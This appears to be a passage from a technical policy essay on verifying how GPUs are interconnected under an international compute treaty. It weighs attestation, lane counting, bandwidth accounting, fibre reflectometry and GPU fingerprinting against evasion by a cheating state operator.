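NVIDIA designed these features to protect a cloud customer from whoever runs the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the features should withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a device that reads the traffic on a circuit board, but that sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA considers it highly impractical to open a chip's package and probe the wires inside.

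That judgement applies better to a cloud customer than to a treaty. Under a treaty, the prover may own the building, run the machines and have years to work on them. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state cheating in secret could assign hundreds of specialists to the job.

NVIDIA's Hopper multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted and relies on trusted switches instead. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but adds that the attacker would need a rare NVLink analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The reply calls the design an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

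### From one server to a rack

Attestation is harder for a disaggregated machine, whose processors, accelerators and switches are separate devices joined by a network. Each device can sign a report about itself, but the verifier also needs evidence that the devices belong to the same machine. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues called attestation for such machines an open question.

Since then, NVIDIA has encrypted NVLink traffic among up to eight Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip among the devices that can attest to their own hardware and firmware. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, including the whole NVLink network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the encryption has almost no effect on performance, but gives no measurements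 for the rack.

These features still attest devices more than the links between them. NVIDIA's documentation for switch trays says that a tray attests its firmware images, startup software and settings, and doesn't mention cables. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, announced a conference talk that June about attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. The challenges they reported included binding separate components together so that an attacker can't relay messages between them or substitute one for another. So NVIDIA's own engineers still considered part of the problem open in mid-2026, even for a single rack wired with copper. A domain spread over eight racks has more components to bind and more cable outside any enclosure.

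### Counting every lane

Handshakes and attestation provide evidence that a link exists. A verifier can also count every port to show that a chip has no other links. If it can account for all of the chip's lanes, none is left for an undeclared link.

Each of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 has 72 NVLink lanes in each direction, for a total of 5,184. If each switch chip has 144 ports, the rack needs 36 switch chips, with two lanes running from every GPU to every switch and no free ports. To reach another rack, the operator would have to add switches or disconnect some GPU lanes. If the operator disconnected one lane from a GPU, the verifier would find that only 71 of that GPU's 72 lanes led to known switches.

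The lanes also have to run at full rate. Otherwise, a hidden bridge on a declared cable could carry data for another chip when the cable was idle, if the GPU's software supported this.

The port count has to include the switches' spare ports and the GPUs' scale-out connections. If every port of every chip and switch ends inside the group or at a meter, the group is closed. This is evidence that the chips belong to the same group and, unlike the other evidence, also shows that there are no undeclared links. It doesn't show that the links are direct, because a bridge that forwards everything at full speed to the declared partner doesn't change the count.

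Counting bytes is much less precise than counting lanes. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* measured bulk writes at 672 gigabytes per second, 228 short of the 900 that a B200's NVLink can carry each way. Software or hidden traffic could explain the gap, and we can't tell which from the measured rate alone. The table shows how much hidden traffic various gaps would allow for Rubin GPUs. The last column gives the time an NVL72 would need to send the 1.34 terabytes of gradients that DeepSeek-R1 produces.

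| Bandwidth not accounted for | Per GPU | Per rack of 72 | Time to send the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 GB/s | 1.3 TB/s | 1 second |
| 0.1% | 1.8 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| 0.01% | 180 MB/s | 13 GB/s | under 2 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 1.8 MB/s | 130 MB/s | about 3 hours |

Lucid proposes a limit of 125 megabytes per second for a rack. To enforce it by subtracting declared traffic from total capacity, the verifier would have to measure that traffic to within about one part in a million. That precision isn't realistic, so the method is better at showing that no large undeclared link exists than at enforcing a tight limit.

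Cable length affects this test indirectly, because an honest operator whose buffers are too small for a long fibre would seem to have unaccounted-for capacity. The verifier would need to know the buffer sizes before drawing any conclusion.

The method works only if the counters have not been tampered with. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. The counter at the other end of a cable gives a cross-check, but the prover usually owns both ends. NVIDIA also disables performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what the customer is computing. Trustworthy port accounting would therefore need separate hardware counters that the prover can't alter.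 A flexHEG interlock would be a natural place for them if it covered the NVLink ports.

### Inspecting the fibre

Inspectors can test whether a link is direct without trusting the chips. Glass scatters a little light back along its whole length, so the reflectometer that measures a fibre's length can also show where the fibre ends. Its trace stops at a packet switch but continues through an optical circuit switch into the fibre on the other side. If the trace runs from one chip's port to the other's, nothing on the path stores or forwards the data.

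A reflectometer can easily measure the reflections over 500 metres. The inspector needs access to both ends of the link and usually has to take it out of service. Co-packaged optics could make access difficult, because the fibre may end at a connector deep inside a server or at the chip package itself. A reflectometer could also miss a small tap. A splitter that diverts 1% of the light weakens the signal by about 0.04 decibels, which is easy to overlook beside the loss of up to two decibels in an optical circuit switch. If the traffic is encrypted, the diverted light is useless to anyone without the key.

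A TPU v4 pod has 6,144 fibres running to its optical switches. At two minutes each, testing them all would take 205 hours, while testing a random sample of 300 would take ten hours. If 1% of the fibres led somewhere undeclared, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, but if only one fibre did, the sample would miss it 95% of the time. Sampling therefore suits a verifier concerned about large-scale rewiring, though one hidden lane can be enough to defeat a bandwidth limit.

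The results hold only until someone touches the cables. Seals and cameras can make them hold longer, and Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures as large as a rack. But a bigger enclosure contains more parts that can fail, and each repair means opening it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. They suggest sealing in spare accelerators. This is easier in a switched rack like the NVL72 than in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the routes through it.

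### Reading the settings of an optical circuit switch

Optical circuit switches need two separate checks, one of the hardware and one of the mirror settings. The verifier can establish once that every fibre runs from a chip to a circuit switch and that the switch is optical. Any connection the operator then makes is direct, whichever way the mirrors point. The settings determine only which chips are neighbours at a given moment.

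A record of those settings takes little storage. A TPU v4 pod has at most 3,072 optical connections at a time. Each connection joins a fibre from one cube to one of 64 possible cubes, so six bits are enough to record which one. A complete snapshot takes about 2.3 kilobytes, and a snapshot every minute would take up about 3.3 megabytes a day.

The record is hard to trust because the operator's software controls the mirrors and could log settings it never used. The verifier could check the record against authenticated handshakes between the chips. If the log shows two fibres connected, the chips at their ends should be able to identify each other over that link. The verifier could also request a connection at random and check that the right two chips identify each other. A packet switch disguised as an optical switch could imitate any of these settings, so the inspector still has to open the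 cabinet or test the light path with a reflectometer. After that, the verifier has to trust the seals on the cabinet and the keys in the chips, whatever the length of the fibre.

### Measuring the bandwidth directly

A bandwidth test can show only that one chip can send data to another faster than a set rate. A slow result does not show that the link lacks the capacity, because the operator may have throttled it. If the sender generates random test data from a short seed, dishonest chips can send the seed and let the receiver recreate the data, which makes a slow link look fast. Monfared and colleagues use timing to check whether data sits in a GPU's own memory. A verifier could adapt the idea by filling both chips' memory with different random data, so that the receiver has no room for a copy of the sender's. The verifier would still have to trust the clock and the identities of the chips.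 Distance affects the result only if the buffers are too small for the length of the fibre, and a fast switch on the path would leave the result unchanged.

### When someone extracts the key

Handshakes and attestation both fail if the prover can copy a chip's private key. A bridge that holds chip B's key can answer as chip B, and a machine that holds several keys can answer as a whole group. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys that location checks rely on. Monfared and colleagues cite research in which attackers broke NVIDIA's confidential computing in practice at low cost.

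Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of a stored key. These differences are hard to copy, and there is no secret to steal. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay have the more detailed results. They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured its pattern of memory delays about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every later pattern matched the first almost perfectly. Their method also distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but those models have different numbers of processing units. The result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, as it would need to in a data centre full of identical GPUs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for that claim.

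Fingerprints also work best when the operator cooperates. A fingerprint is a set of numbers, so a dishonest host could record it and send it again. Alpay and Alpay's certificate includes a hash of the measuring program, but anyone can calculate that hash without running the program on the GPU. A verifier could make old recordings useless by asking for a different measurement each time.

A fresh fingerprint would strengthen the evidence of which GPU replied, whatever the length of the cable, but it wouldn't show what lies on the path to that GPU. Alpay and Alpay's full memory measurement of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, and a bridge that passed the request to the real GPU in another hall and returned its answer would add only microseconds.
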